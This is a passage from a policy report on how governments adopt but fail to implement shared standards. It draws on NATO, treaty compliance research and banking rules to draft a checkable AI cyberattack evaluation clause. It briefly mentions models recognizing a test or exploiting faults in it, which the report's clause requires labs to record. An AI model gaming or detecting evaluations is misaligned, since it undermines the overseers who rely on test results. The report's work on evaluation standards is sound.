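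So the comparison can't show that a yearly test would have prevented the 14 artillery reservations. It supports the narrower conclusion that governments will submit their products to a shared test with a penalty for failure, and keep doing so for decades, if the test is affordable and they agree on what counts as passing.

An AI evaluation could resemble either case. A model's score on a cyberattack test depends on the model's version, its tools, its computing time and the network it attacks. If each laboratory chooses its own conditions, the combinations multiply as they do for artillery, and the results may not be comparable. In the invented test that the twelve fictional countries adopted, the standard fixes the tools and computing time, much as NATO's testers fire every cartridge through the same weapons. This makes a shared check far more practical, but the results provide less information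 about tools that the standard leaves out.

### A withdrawn tank standard and the rules at home

STANAG 4385 covered 120 mm ammunition for smoothbore tank guns. Tasman reports that NATO cancelled its old standards for 105 mm and 120 mm tank guns more than a decade ago, apparently including this one. The standards had become obsolete, and some countries thought they hindered innovation. The war in Ukraine has since prompted NATO's experts to study an update. NATO could therefore cancel such a standard even after a country had fully implemented it, and while tanks with 120 mm guns were still in service.

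Even a current standard may not let allies share ammunition. *Turning standard ammunition into sharable ammunition* (NATO Review, 2023) presents the results of a survey of three of NATO's eight multinational battlegroups, which the NATO Standardization Office and a team from the US Army War College conducted in February and March 2023. The main obstacle was procedural rather than technical. Thomas Lauge Nielsen, summarizing the article in European Security & Defence, gives the example of a tank round made and tested to STANAG 4385 and a tank with a gun designed to fire it. National policy may still require a long and expensive qualification process before the crew may load the round. (Nielsen does not mention that NATO had cancelled its tank-gun standards.) Transport and storage rules add to the difficulty, and airworthiness rules are stricter still.

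People also misunderstood the rules. Soldiers often believed that swapping ammunition with an ally would break national procedures when it wouldn't, so a battlegroup could avoid practising exchanges that were allowed. People at higher levels of command tended to assume, wrongly in almost every case, that the restrictions would fall away in wartime, so commanders could be counting on exchanges that would still be forbidden.

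The survey covered fewer than half the battlegroups, and soldiers in the field can report more reliably on paperwork than on chamber pressure. Some national caution is also justified. *Standards & Regulation* (ISC Defence Intelligence, 2026) reports that in Ukraine, rounds certified for one barrel gave unacceptable results in another of the same nominal calibre. Still, an official planning a shared AI test should take the survey seriously. A government could ratify the test while keeping a secrecy or procurement rule that bars its laboratory from using another country's results, and its ratification would not reveal the problem.

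### Two standards for military data

A standard can also fail because the people who wrote it avoided a disagreement. *The Role of Standards in Fostering Capability Evolution* (Schmid, Triezenberg and colleagues, 2022), a study by the research organization RAND, examined two standards for exchanging military data, based partly on interviews with engineers who had worked on them.

The first, STANAG 4607, sets the format for data from radars that detect vehicles moving on the ground. American forces in the Gulf War of 1990–1991 had used a contractor's private format, which carried limited data to a few army stations. Engineers tested a draft of the new standard in The Hague in October 2004 and found, among other faults, that it described coordinates in conflicting ways. NATO promulgated the first edition in March 2005 and corrected such errors in later ones. A US Air Force laboratory gave users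 software to read and validate the data, and a large database in the common format. Its roughly 3,300 users have a practical reason to follow the standard that has little to do with any promise to NATO.

The RAND researchers call STANAG 4607 widely adopted. Of the platforms (aircraft, satellites or other vehicles) that carry the radar, they identify at least ten American, two British and one NATO-owned that have implemented it. The standard has codes for more than 50 platforms. The implementation counts are minimums, but they suggest that a NATO standard can succeed while one country does most of the implementing. The standard's custodian approved a programme of interoperability tests only in March 2019, 14 years after the first edition.

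The second standard, Link 16, governs a jam-resistant radio network that aircraft, ships and ground units use to share a picture of the battlefield. STANAG 5516 is NATO's version of the standard's message rules. During the 1980s the US Army, Navy and Air Force implemented Link 16 differently. One engineer recalled that there was almost a "tacit agreement" to word disputed passages ambiguously enough that each service could read them as it liked.

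The effects of this ambiguity became clear in the Gulf War. The Navy required an aircraft to check in when it joined the network, but the Air Force had made this step optional, and its aircraft skipped it. Air Force controllers could direct Air Force fighters but not the Navy's F-14s, and Navy controllers had the opposite problem. Yet each service could have claimed to be following Link 16. Both belonged to one country's defence department, so there is little reason to expect twelve governments to read a vague sentence the same way. The same engineer, who had worked on Link 16 for more than 30 years, explained that testers had missed the fault because most development tests were "scripted for success". After the war, the standard was revised to remove the ambiguity.

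Besides ambiguity, variation arises because each service can choose which revision of the American message standard to adopt, and because obsolete rules remain in the standard when existing equipment relies on them. The standard now runs to more than 14,000 pages, compared with 107 for STANAG 4607.

Link 16 is also a rare case in this record where someone measured whether a standard achieves its purpose. In the mid-1990s the US Air Force compared F-15C fighters that had only voice radio with others that also had Link 16. Over more than 12,000 sorties, the fighters with Link 16 outperformed the others by a factor of 2.6. Unlike a count of ratifications, the trial compared results with and without the system, but it tested the whole system within one air force, not the benefit of allies agreeing on it.

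### Measuring whether forces can work together

NATO can regularly test whether its members' systems work together. At the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise (CWIX), allies and partners try out specifications for command systems. Engineers can discover that two systems do not exchange messages, even when both governments have reported implementing the relevant standard. However, CWIX concentrates on experimental systems and those close to entering service, so a good result there is little evidence that the older equipment most units still use will work together.

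The larger problem is that NATO can't easily combine what it learns. Deni and colleagues conclude that after decades of work the allies still cannot fully and accurately measure their interoperability, or ability to operate together. NATO has more than a thousand standards but no common format for recording the results of exercises. Its lessons-learned database has several hundred entries tagged "interoperability", but no structured way to extract the findings, and contributors mostly write about what went wrong.

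The allies have a rough scale for how well their forces operate together. At level 0 they cannot operate together. At level 1 they stay out of each other's way, at level 2 they have compatible procedures, and at level 3 they work as one force. Technology matters at each level, but so do common procedures, trust between people and a shared language.

The British Army developed a tool for applying this scale but stopped for lack of resources. The US Army has the most mature tool, in which trained observers answer sets of questions. Deni and colleagues found that it combines yes-or-no answers with ratings from 0 to 3, which cannot sensibly be averaged. The questions also lean towards technology, and the US Army controls any changes to them. The researchers suggest that NATO should standardize the data format and let countries use their own tools. They also warn that countries may behave differently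 when they know they are being assessed, and may resist a score that could embarrass them.

NATO is also looking for ways around its slow committees. In November 2026, Shephard's *NATO looks for answers to overcome standards hurdles and improve procurement* reported that NATO hoped to use AI to connect different countries' command systems. If this works, some standards for data formats may matter less. The same approach would help much less with AI evaluations, because software can convert one laboratory's report into another's format but cannot supply the results of a test the laboratory never ran.

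### How far the record applies to AI

NATO's figures do not yield a general rate of implementation, so a government cannot use them to predict how many of twelve countries will carry out an AI standard. The eleven publications come from a briefing whose stated theme was "reviving interoperability", which may have favored the selection of weak cases. The artillery problem became famous because a war exposed it, and standards that work get little press coverage.

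The record is a better guide to where faults go unnoticed. Suppose that, in the invented cyberattack test, one laboratory counts a step as complete when the model finds a password, and another only when the model uses the password to log in. Testing the same model, the first laboratory reports 14 completed steps and the second reports 9. Both reports are truthful, and both governments have implemented the standard as they understand it. The Gulf War exposed a disagreement of this sort because a controller could not direct an aircraft. The disagreement between the two AI laboratories would go unnoticed unless somebody arranged for them to test the same model and compare the scores.

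The comparison is also limited because AI models change faster than ammunition. NATO has been testing 7.62 mm cartridges since the 1950s, and a yearly sample makes sense for a factory that makes the same design for years. An AI developer may replace its model within months, so a laboratory that tested one version a year would leave several untested. If a testing programme took 14 years to start, the models it was meant for would already have been replaced.

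It is also unclear from the record why governments don't fully accept standards. The best-known explanation of the 14 artillery reservations came from an admiral who wanted them removed, not from the governments that made them. Some of those governments may have had guns that the standard did not suit.

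## Why governments adopt standards and do not carry them out

A government that signs a standard and does not apply it may lack the people or the money to do so. It may have read the text differently from its neighbours, or face opposition from an industry or a ministry that thinks the standard costs too much. Or it may never have meant to apply it. These causes are hard to tell apart from outside, because in each case the government reports that it has adopted the standard. They need different remedies, though, because a grant will not persuade a government that is protecting a local company, and threats will not help one that lacks engineers.

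In the invented case of the twelve countries and the cyberattack test, only four governments test every model their rule covers. Suppose a visitor with unusually good access found out what the other eight were doing.

| Invented countries | What they do | Cause | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Use a neighbour's results, as they always planned to | No intention of running the test | Letting countries say openly that they rely on another's results |
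| Two | Have money for a laboratory but cannot find anyone to run it | Lack of capacity | Borrowed staff or a shared laboratory |
| One | Tests only as many models as it has computing time for | Lack of capacity | More computing time |
| One | Tests new models but not updated versions of old ones | Unclear requirement | A sentence on whether an update counts as a new model |
| One | Exempts its own developer, which threatened to move abroad | Cost and domestic opposition | Making the exemption visible and expensive |

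The three countries that never intended to run the test are not wholly to blame. The standard required every country to do its own testing, and a country that preferred to use a neighbour's results had no formal way to declare this. A NATO member in that position could have entered a reservation. Rewriting the testing clause would probably do more to bring these three countries into compliance than any inspection.

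In practice, it is hard to tell whether a government is unable or unwilling to carry out a standard, partly because governments have reasons to misdescribe the cause. Walter (2004), in *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards?*, studied East Asian governments that had promised to adopt international financial standards, some of them as a condition of loans. He pointed out that a government can deliberately underfund an agency, and that a borrower will usually prefer to blame a failure on something beyond its control. Offering help is a rough way to check. If a ministry says it cannot find engineers but turns down a neighbouring country's offer to lend it two, a shortage of engineers is probably not the main problem, though the ministry may have refused because a secrecy rule keeps foreigners out of the laboratory.

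### Help or enforcement

Scholars of international agreements have argued for decades over which cause is the most common. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) made the classic case that governments seldom break a treaty on purpose, so most failures call for help and clarification. They reasoned that a government joins only by consent, often after years of negotiation, so the terms should suit it reasonably well. Once the treaty is in force, in their view, officials follow it by default because they don't have time to keep reassessing whether it serves their country's interests, and an official who proposed an outright violation would need to give strong reasons.

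"On Compliance", a 1993 paper by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, traces most apparent treaty violations to ambiguous wording, lack of capacity and the time that large changes take. Its best evidence on capacity comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Four years after governments signed it, only about half of the members had fully met their duty to report their annual consumption of these chemicals. A group of experts found that most of the countries that had not reported were developing countries, and that for the most part they could not do so without technical help, so threatening them would have been pointless. Rich governments also fall short. UN inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, although both countries presumably wanted their export controls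 to work.

Chayes and Chayes give a more troubling example of ambiguity. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence without breaking its treaty with the Soviet Union on such systems. The Defense Department set up a legal unit to check each planned test against detailed internal rules. The unit worked conscientiously and found that the tests complied, often because of design limits that an outsider could not necessarily observe. But the rules were secret, and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. Chayes and Chayes doubted that the Americans would have accepted the same assurance from the Soviet Union. A national AI institute that decides for itself what a shared test requires, and keeps its reasoning secret, could be just as sincere and still fail to convince other countries.

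They adopted the assumption that governments tend to comply because it directs attention to remedies that people actually use. They did not claim to have proved it, and thought nobody could measure the general level of compliance. They also conceded that some states had joined human rights treaties without seriously intending to keep them, but thought most treaties could survive a fair amount of non-compliance, much as American police tolerate drivers who go ten miles an hour over the limit. Such tolerance is riskier for AI than for roads, because if eleven countries test carefully and the twelfth lets its developer release a dangerous model, people in all twelve may be able to misuse it.

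The main reply came three years later, when Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally high but doubted that this was good news. They imagined a school board member who counts the mistakes at school concerts. The orchestras in her district have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals, yet they make no more mistakes than the orchestras in a district that kept them all. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that her orchestras may have switched to easier music, from Mahler to Haydn.

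Governments choose which treaties to join, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore only mean that they chose treaties that were easy to comply with. Downs and colleagues measured how difficult a treaty is by its "depth", the extent to which it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway.

They used a model of two countries with tariffs of 100% to show why depth matters. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if it keeps its own tariff while the other cuts. The only punishment is that the cheated country abandons the treaty for a while. Two periods of punishment are enough to hold both countries to a cut of 5%. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Even a threat to abandon the treaty for good cannot sustain a cut of more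 than about 37%. The figures depend on their assumptions, including how much the countries value the future, but the pattern plausibly applies to any burdensome measure that a rival might skip.

Their historical cases include violations that confusion and poverty don't explain well. Under the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, the United States restricted sugar imports and Japan restricted beef and citrus. Both governments were capable and had good lawyers, but they broke or bent the rules, mainly to please domestic producers who wanted protection.

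The Montreal Protocol supports both schools. The failure to report seems to reflect a lack of capacity. But Downs and colleagues cite research suggesting that the treaty's early cuts mostly required what polluters were already willing to do. If so, good compliance with those cuts is weak evidence that countries would comply with harder ones. Both findings may be right, since one concerns reporting and the other concerns cuts.

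The argument for enforcement is weakest on deep agreements that worked without much of it, such as the treaty that cut American and Soviet strategic warheads by about 40%. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody knows what Moscow would have done without the treaty. That may be true, but it is also a convenient way to set aside a case that doesn't fit their argument. The argument against enforcement relies on an assumption nobody can test, which is a poor basis for deciding to go without penalties.

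NATO's record offers some support for each explanation. Filing an implementation report takes very little effort, yet most allies still had not filed one for the eleven publications in the 2020 briefing. This fits Chayes and Chayes's finding that reporting was generally disappointing, which they attributed to low priority and overstretched offices. But a NATO member may also exclude the hardest chapter of a standard by reservation and then comply perfectly with the rest, in which case its compliance is perfect largely because it left out the difficult part.

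A shared AI test is likely to include both easy and hard duties. Sending a score to eleven other governments is easy, and a country that fails to do it probably needs a form and a reminder. Holding back a home company's best model for a month because of a bad score is much harder. If the twelve invented countries announced after a year that they had met 95% of their duties, the first question would be whether any of those duties had required a country to give up something it valued.

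### Form without practice

Some institutions employ people but change very little. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) offers an explanation that does not assume anyone is cheating. An organization needs to look like a proper organization of its kind to get money and public trust, so it acquires the departments and procedures that people expect, whether or not these help with the work. For example, a firm puts up No Smoking signs and opens a safety department partly because it would look negligent without them.

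The formal rules then often clash with the daily work. Organizations respond by separating the two, which sociologists call decoupling. They delegate the work to professionals, keep their goals vague, avoid collecting data that would show how well they perform, and treat inspection as a ceremony. Outsiders such as accreditors and government agencies tend to go along with this, because they also find it easier to accept a credential than to examine the work behind it. Meyer and Rowan insist that the participants' good faith is not fraudulent, and that it may even help people do their best under rules that do not fit their work.

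Meyer and Rowan observed that a customer or a government can inspect a car and reject it, but that it is much harder to show that a high-school diploma is worthless. An AI test report is more like the diploma. It certifies that competent people looked for something, but a reader cannot tell from a low score whether the model was weak or the testers were. Meyer and Rowan were proposing a theory, illustrated largely with examples from American schools, hospitals and firms, so their work does not show how often national AI institutes would end up this way, though it does suggest looking at what an institute avoids measuring.

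The same thing happens between governments when rich countries encourage poorer ones to copy their institutions. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2013), in *Looking Like a State*, call this isomorphic mimicry: a country adopts the outward form of a working institution, which hides that its own does not work. They also describe "premature load bearing", in which outsiders put highly unrealistic demands on a young organization and so undermine the learning and political support it needs. A ministry team of four would be at risk of this if a new standard required it to test every frontier model. The team would have to either admit failure in the first month or write reports without doing all the testing.

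Donors share the blame. Devpolicy's *Confronting capability traps* quotes the three researchers as saying that donors find money spent and reforms under way much more attractive measures of success than whether anything works better. An AI summit would make the same mistake if it measured success by counting new institutes.

The best figures on governments pretending to comply with standards come from finance. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, most governments in the region pledged to adopt international standards for banks and company accounts. Walter argued that governments are likely to pretend when real compliance is expensive and outsiders find it hard to check. The costs of bank regulation fall immediately on banks and their borrowers, while the benefits come later and are shared by everybody. Banks therefore have good reason to lobby against it, and the public mostly does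 not notice.

He compared two standards. The first, for publishing economic data, costs companies little, and anyone can check on a public website whether a country meets it. By the end of 2003, eight of the ten major East Asian economies met it. The second, for company accounts, is costly and hard to check, and none of the ten had fully adopted it. Because the standards differ in both cost and ease of checking, the comparison cannot show which matters more. It also compares open acceptance with open refusal, so it is not really a case of pretence.

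Bank capital is a better example. An international rule required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, and about 90% of the countries in a World Bank survey had adopted it. In early 2002 Indonesia's main banks reported an average of 19.3%, against 12.4% for American banks. Yet the rating agency Moody's gave Indonesian banks an average financial strength grade of E, its lowest, and American banks a B. Much of the discrepancy came from differences in national accounting rules. DBS, a Singaporean bank, had to disclose that its Thai subsidiary's bad loans would be about five times higher under Singapore's rules. The subsidiary was solvent under Thai rules but insolvent under Singapore's.

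In his later book *Governing finance*, Walter called such results "mock" compliance and found varying degrees of it in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand. In his earlier paper, he acknowledged that strict rules might have closed many of these countries' banks in the middle of a crisis, and that leniency may have been the only workable choice. He also noted that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which assessed the standards, had reason to keep quiet, since saying that a country's banks were short of capital could start a run on them. Singapore and Hong Kong complied much more fully, mainly because the crisis had hurt them less and they could afford to.

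### When pretending pays

A small model brings these arguments together. Let *s* be the benefit of membership, such as prestige and access to other countries' results. Let *b* be the benefit the country itself gets from the practice, and *c* what the practice costs. A country that adopts the standard only on paper avoids *c*, but it pays *k* to keep up the pretence, since somebody has to write the reports. It also runs a chance *p* of detection, which would bring a loss *F*. The three choices pay:

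- real implementation: *s* + *b* − *c*
- paper adoption: *s* − *k* − *pF*
- staying out: 0

Real implementation beats pretence when *s* + *b* − *c* is greater than *s* − *k* − *pF*, which simplifies to

*b* + *k* + *pF* > *c*.

The benefit of membership cancels out because honest members and pretenders both receive it. With invented values of *c* = 10, *b* = 3, *k* = 1 and *F* = 20, the condition becomes 4 + 20*p* > 10, so the chance of detection must exceed 0.3.

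Membership still affects whether the country joins. With these values, the net benefit of real implementation is *s* − 7, which is −2 if *s* = 5 and 1 if *s* = 8.

| Chance of detection | Paper adoption pays, *s* = 5 | Best choice, *s* = 5 | Paper adoption pays, *s* = 8 | Best choice, *s* = 8 |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---|
| 0.10 | 2 | Pretend | 5 | Pretend |
| 0.25 | −1 | Stay out | 2 | Pretend |
| 0.40 | −4 | Stay out | −1 | Implement |

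In the middle row, where the detection rate is 0.25, raising the benefit of membership from 5 to 8 turns a country that would have stayed out into a pretender. Offering prestige and privileges to gain more signatories therefore attracts honest members only if somebody checks whether they comply.

The size of *F* matters as much. If the only penalty is expulsion, a pretender loses roughly the benefit of membership, so *F* is about equal to *s*. If both are 8, the chance of detection must exceed 0.75. If both are 5, even certain detection is not enough, because 3 + 1 + 5 is less than 10. Mistaken accusations also raise the required chance of detecting a pretender. If inspectors wrongly accuse one honest country in ten, it rises from 0.3 to 0.4, because honest countries then risk the penalty too.

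Both schools' arguments fit the inequality. Help reduces *c*, and if borrowed staff and computing time lower it from 10 to 6, a detection rate just above 0.1 is enough to make the country comply. Clearer wording raises *p*, because an inspector can't catch a country breaking a rule that nobody can interpret. An undemanding standard already has a low *c*. At *c* = 3 the country complies even if nobody checks, so a researcher who studied only such standards would conclude that checking was unnecessary.

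The history of oil pollution from tankers shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of detection and punishment. From 1954 to 1978, an international limit on how much oil tankers could discharge at sea had little success. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which inspectors can see in port. Almost all tankers complied, although the tanks were expensive. Scholars who favour help and openness cite this as evidence for their view. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could now also detain a ship without the right certificate, at great cost to its owner. The new rule raised both the chance of detection (*p*) and the penalty (*F*), so the case does not show that either would have been enough alone.

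The model treats a government as a single actor, but the foreign ministry may enjoy the prestige while the economy ministry handles the company's complaints. It also assumes that the country chooses whether to comply, so it does not cover officials who believe their laboratory already meets the standard. A country that cannot find engineers at any price cannot comply, so a higher chance of detection or a larger penalty affects only whether it pretends to comply or leaves the agreement.

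### Radios and safety tests

An army that ignores a radio standard has trouble talking to its allies at the next exercise. Its own benefit from following the standard (*b*) is large, perhaps larger than the cost (*c*), and if *b* exceeds *c*, nobody needs to monitor the country. Economists call this a coordination game, in which each country does best by doing the same as the others. In what Downs and colleagues call a mixed-motive game, each side wants the others to comply but would rather not comply itself. They warned that methods that secure compliance in coordination games, such as rules for bank transfers between countries, might fail in mixed-motive games.

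AI safety testing is mostly of the second kind. Suppose that when one of the twelve invented countries tests properly, it prevents harm worth 36, spread evenly over all twelve. That country gets 3 of this benefit and spends 10 on testing. If all twelve test, each gets 36 and spends 10, so all are much better off than if nobody tests. But each would do even better by leaving the testing to the other eleven. The temptation to do so is probably stronger in practice, because a second or third test of the same model adds less than the first.

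A country that is home to a developer may even gain by skipping the test, because its company can release a model while a foreign rival waits for a score. Any harm may come months later in another country, and investigators may be unable to trace it to a particular model, let alone to the skipped test.

This limits what NATO's experience can teach, but less than it might seem, because not all NATO standards are like the radio standard. The artillery reservations followed commercial interests, at least by Admiral Bauer's account, and an ally that neglects a manual on environmental management will hardly notice the effect at the next exercise. Even an obvious private benefit was not always enough. The American services needed Link 16 to work between them but still implemented it differently until the Gulf War. NATO's record is therefore a good guide to vague drafting and empty reports, but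 a poor guide to how governments behave when they gain by cheating. Banking standards are closer to AI in that respect because their costs are concentrated and their benefits are shared.

Testing does bring some private benefits, and a standard can build on them. A government that plans to run a model in its own tax office or power grid wants to know what the model can do, whatever other countries think. A country that expects cyberattacks can learn from a good test what its defenders will soon face, and the staff who ran the test can advise them. A developer may welcome a test at home if foreign governments accept the result, because one test then replaces several. These benefits are largest when a test protects the country's own systems, and smallest when the country earns money from selling a model and the people it might harm live mostly elsewhere. The two invented countries with frontier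 developers could easily be in that last position.

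## Writing a standard whose implementation can be checked

A government that gains by skipping a test will usually choose the least demanding interpretation of the standard that its neighbours will tolerate. Drafters can't make that government want to run the test, but they can word the standard precisely enough to leave it fewer lenient interpretations. Precise wording also protects honest governments from the trouble the American military services had with Link 16, when each interpreted the same text differently.

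### Six drafting steps

1. State the purpose.
2. Separate the mandatory core from the options.
3. Turn each requirement into an act that an outsider could observe.
4. Name the evidence for each act.
5. Set a date for each act.
6. Fix the review cycle.

The purpose should include the decision the results will inform. AISI reports that INESIA, France's evaluation institute, advises evaluators with limited resources to settle first who will use their work, for what decision, and which results would change the next step. For the twelve invented countries, the decision might be whether a developer must add safeguards before releasing a model. Drafters also need to settle how alike national practices must be. NATO distinguishes compatibility (things work together), interchangeability (one can replace another) and commonality (everyone uses the same thing). Three of the invented countries want to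 rely on a neighbour's scores, so the scores must be interchangeable, though the laboratories need not be identical.

In NATO's directive, "shall" and "must" mark duties, "should" marks recommendations and "may" marks options. Sorting every sentence this way tends to expose disagreements that vaguer verbs would hide. The core set of duties should probably be small. If there are forty and a poor country can meet only thirty, its government has to either stay out or pretend to comply.

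A requirement is easier to check when it specifies an act, a deadline and the evidence to be produced. Two honest officials could disagree about whether a country has met a requirement to "maintain sufficient testing capacity." They are less likely to disagree if the requirement is "By 1 March, test a model that the other countries choose, and send them the complete log." The best evidence is something that a laboratory produces by doing the work and would struggle to fake. A log is therefore better than a director's signed statement, which takes a minute to write whether or not anyone ran the test.

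A deadline can be a calendar date or a period that runs from an event, such as ten working days after the last attempt, but "promptly" is neither. A country that does not yet know when it can start should give a date by which it will know. This would close the gap that NATO leaves by accepting undated promises.

NATO's five-year review cycle is far too slow for frontier models, and a yearly review would be more realistic. But it is worth copying NATO's rule that the working group must consider countries' reservations and comments at each review, because complaints then reach the people who can change the text.

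### Processes, methods and results

A standard can govern how an organization manages its work, how a laboratory performs a test, or what result a model must achieve. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, is a management standard for organizations that develop or use AI. It requires an organization to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify that the organization does this. The standard does not prescribe a particular cyberattack test or a score that a model must reach. A developer whose own risk assessment did not call for such a test could therefore be certified and still release a model that nobody had tested for cyberattacks.

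The invented duties below show what a country could satisfy on paper under each approach.

| What the standard fixes | Invented duty | What a country can do on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Management process | Keep a procedure for testing frontier models | Write the procedure, appoint a committee and file its minutes |
| Test method | Run the agreed cyberattack test on each model | Run it with little effort and report a low score |
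| Required result | Bar release if the model takes over the network in more than one attempt in ten | Choose easy conditions, so that the model stays under the limit |

A required result is only as strict as the method used to test for it, even though it looks like the strictest of these. In cyberattack tests, unlike ammunition tests, a low score favors the developer, and a laboratory can get one by testing badly. A government that wants a home company's model on the market therefore has a reason to test it carelessly, and a release limit strengthens that reason.

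For a first edition, the twelve countries would probably do best to specify the method and require a few management duties, mainly record-keeping. They could agree on a release limit once they trusted one another's scores. Until then, though, a dangerous model could complete the procedure and still go on sale.

### The Network's guidance

Governments have begun to agree on methods for one class of tests, automated evaluations, in which software grades a model's answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its *Best Practice* for these tests in July 2026. The grader is often another language model, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026).

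Evaluators should begin by defining the capability they want to measure, what they are leaving out, and why the chosen test measures it. They should then record, among other things:

- the model version and the provider that ran it, since providers can run the same model with materially different capabilities;
- the settings, including how much reasoning the model could do before answering;
- whether safeguards were on, and any attempt to get around them;
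- the number of attempts at each item, and how the evaluator combined them into a score;
- the exact version of the test code, with full logs of inputs and outputs;
- the uncertainty of the result, for example as a confidence interval;
- any statement by the model that it recognized the test.

The guidance is especially useful on elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. A model may fail because the prompt was unclear, so evaluators try different prompts and settings. If they do this on the same questions they later use for scoring, the score will overstate the model's ability. As a starting point, the Network suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the questions for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score only. It calls failing to separate tuning from scoring one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

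Evaluators should always grade different models' answers by the same criteria, but they don't always need to use the same prompts. To learn the best a model can do, they may need a prompt tailored to it. A shared standard that fixed every prompt would make scores look comparable but would understate what some models can do.

The guidance doesn't cover agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps, as in the twelve countries' cyberattack test. Many of the same practices apply, but evaluators must look elsewhere for advice on matters such as isolating the test network. The Network plans to pay particular attention to agentic capabilities next. The guidance also doesn't explain how to interpret results. The Network's members leave open whether cheaper versions of evaluations are good practice and what evaluators with little money should do first, both of which a ministry with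 four staff needs to know.

The guidance is only advice, but it is a good source of wording for a binding standard. A drafter could change "should" to "shall" wherever the recommended act leaves a record, such as documenting a setting. The change would achieve little where the recommendation is only to "consider" something, because an outsider can't check whether evaluators did.

### Rewriting one clause

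Suppose that the first draft of the twelve countries' standard contains this sentence: "Models shall be adequately tested for cyber risk." It doesn't say who must test, which models they must test, or when. "Adequately" lets each laboratory set its own requirement. A tighter version might read as follows, with every figure invented:

> 1. From 1 January 2029, the national laboratory shall run edition 1 of the Cyberattack Test on every frontier model before its developer releases it in the country. An updated model counts as a new model if the developer has trained it further or given it new tools.
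> 2. The laboratory shall test the version that the developer intends to release, with cyber safeguards off, and shall record that version's identifier.
> 3. The model shall have the tools and computing time listed in Annex A, no internet access and no human help.
> 4. Before scoring, the laboratory shall spend at least 80 staff hours improving prompts and settings on practice networks. It shall not use the scoring network for this work.
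> 5. The laboratory shall make 20 scored attempts. A step counts as complete only when the model has used the access it gained.
> 6. The laboratory shall report the average number of completed steps and the share of attempts that reached full control, each with a 95% confidence interval, on the form in Annex B. It shall attach the list of settings it tried and note any sign that the model recognized the test or exploited a fault in it.
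> 7. The laboratory shall send the report to the other eleven countries within ten working days of the last attempt, and at least five working days before release.
> 8. A country may rely on another participating laboratory's report if it has named that laboratory in advance.

The second sentence of paragraph 1 helps the country that tested new models but not updates. Paragraph 5 settles whether finding a password counts as a step or whether the model must also log in with it. Paragraph 8 lets the three countries without laboratories comply honestly.

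The number of attempts affects what a test can show. If a model takes over the network with probability *q* on each independent attempt, its chance of doing so at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If it never succeeds in *n* attempts, *q* could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), at 95% confidence.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one takeover if *q* = 10% | Highest plausible success rate after no takeovers |
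|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 95% |
| 5 | 41% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 14% |
| 50 | 99% | 6% |

A laboratory that made one attempt would miss this model's ability nine times in ten, while one that made 20 attempts would miss it about one time in eight. Both could say they had tested the model. Even 20 failures would not show that a model can't take over the network, because it might still succeed once in seven attempts, so the report should give the interval as well as the score.

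The 80-hour minimum is the weakest part of the clause. Staff can spend the hours badly, and a minimum easily becomes the normal amount. An expert could tell from the list of settings they tried whether they had made a serious effort, but not how much a better team could have drawn out of the model.

### Which exceptions to allow

A country can use a reservation to exclude or weaken even a precise clause for itself. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a reservation as a statement, whatever it is called, by which a state joining a treaty seeks to exclude or modify the legal effect of certain provisions for itself. A state may make a reservation unless the treaty prohibits it, the treaty permits only specified reservations that don't include it, or it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A parallel 1986 convention, reproduced in *The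 Vienna Conventions on the Law of Treaties*, a commentary edited by Corten and Klein, sets the same limits for treaties that include international organizations.

These rules apply to written agreements governed by international law, whatever their titles. The clearest AI example is the framework convention that the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened for signature in Vilnius. CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* describes it as the first legally binding international treaty focused on AI governance. The rules don't apply to the Network's guidance or to the EU's AI Act, which is legislation rather than a treaty. They almost certainly don't apply to the September call or the Paris Declaration either, since both read as political promises. If the twelve countries chose a political agreement instead of a treaty, they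 would have to write their own rules on exceptions into it.

Drafters could borrow from the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, whose guidelines appear in the Centre for International Law's *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011). Under these guidelines, a state makes a reservation if it says it will meet an obligation by a different method that it considers equivalent, so a government that prefers its own cyberattack test would have to list this as an exception. Choosing between options that a treaty offers is not a reservation, so a country could use paragraph 8 of the invented clause without making one. After joining, a state can't add a reservation unless the treaty allows it or no other party objects. NATO allies, by contrast, may change their answers at any time.

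The simplest rule is to forbid reservations. The Council of Europe's convention comes close, permitting only one, which lets federal states adapt their obligations to the division of powers between central and regional government. But its other terms leave parties a good deal of flexibility. The convention excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Their duty to require testing before first use applies only "where appropriate".

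Each party also chooses how to deal with private companies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records that Norway and the EU undertook to apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". Their obligations concerning AI developers could therefore differ considerably without any of them making a reservation. A ban on reservations can lead countries to settle disagreements with vague wording, which applies to every country instead of only the one that wanted an exception.

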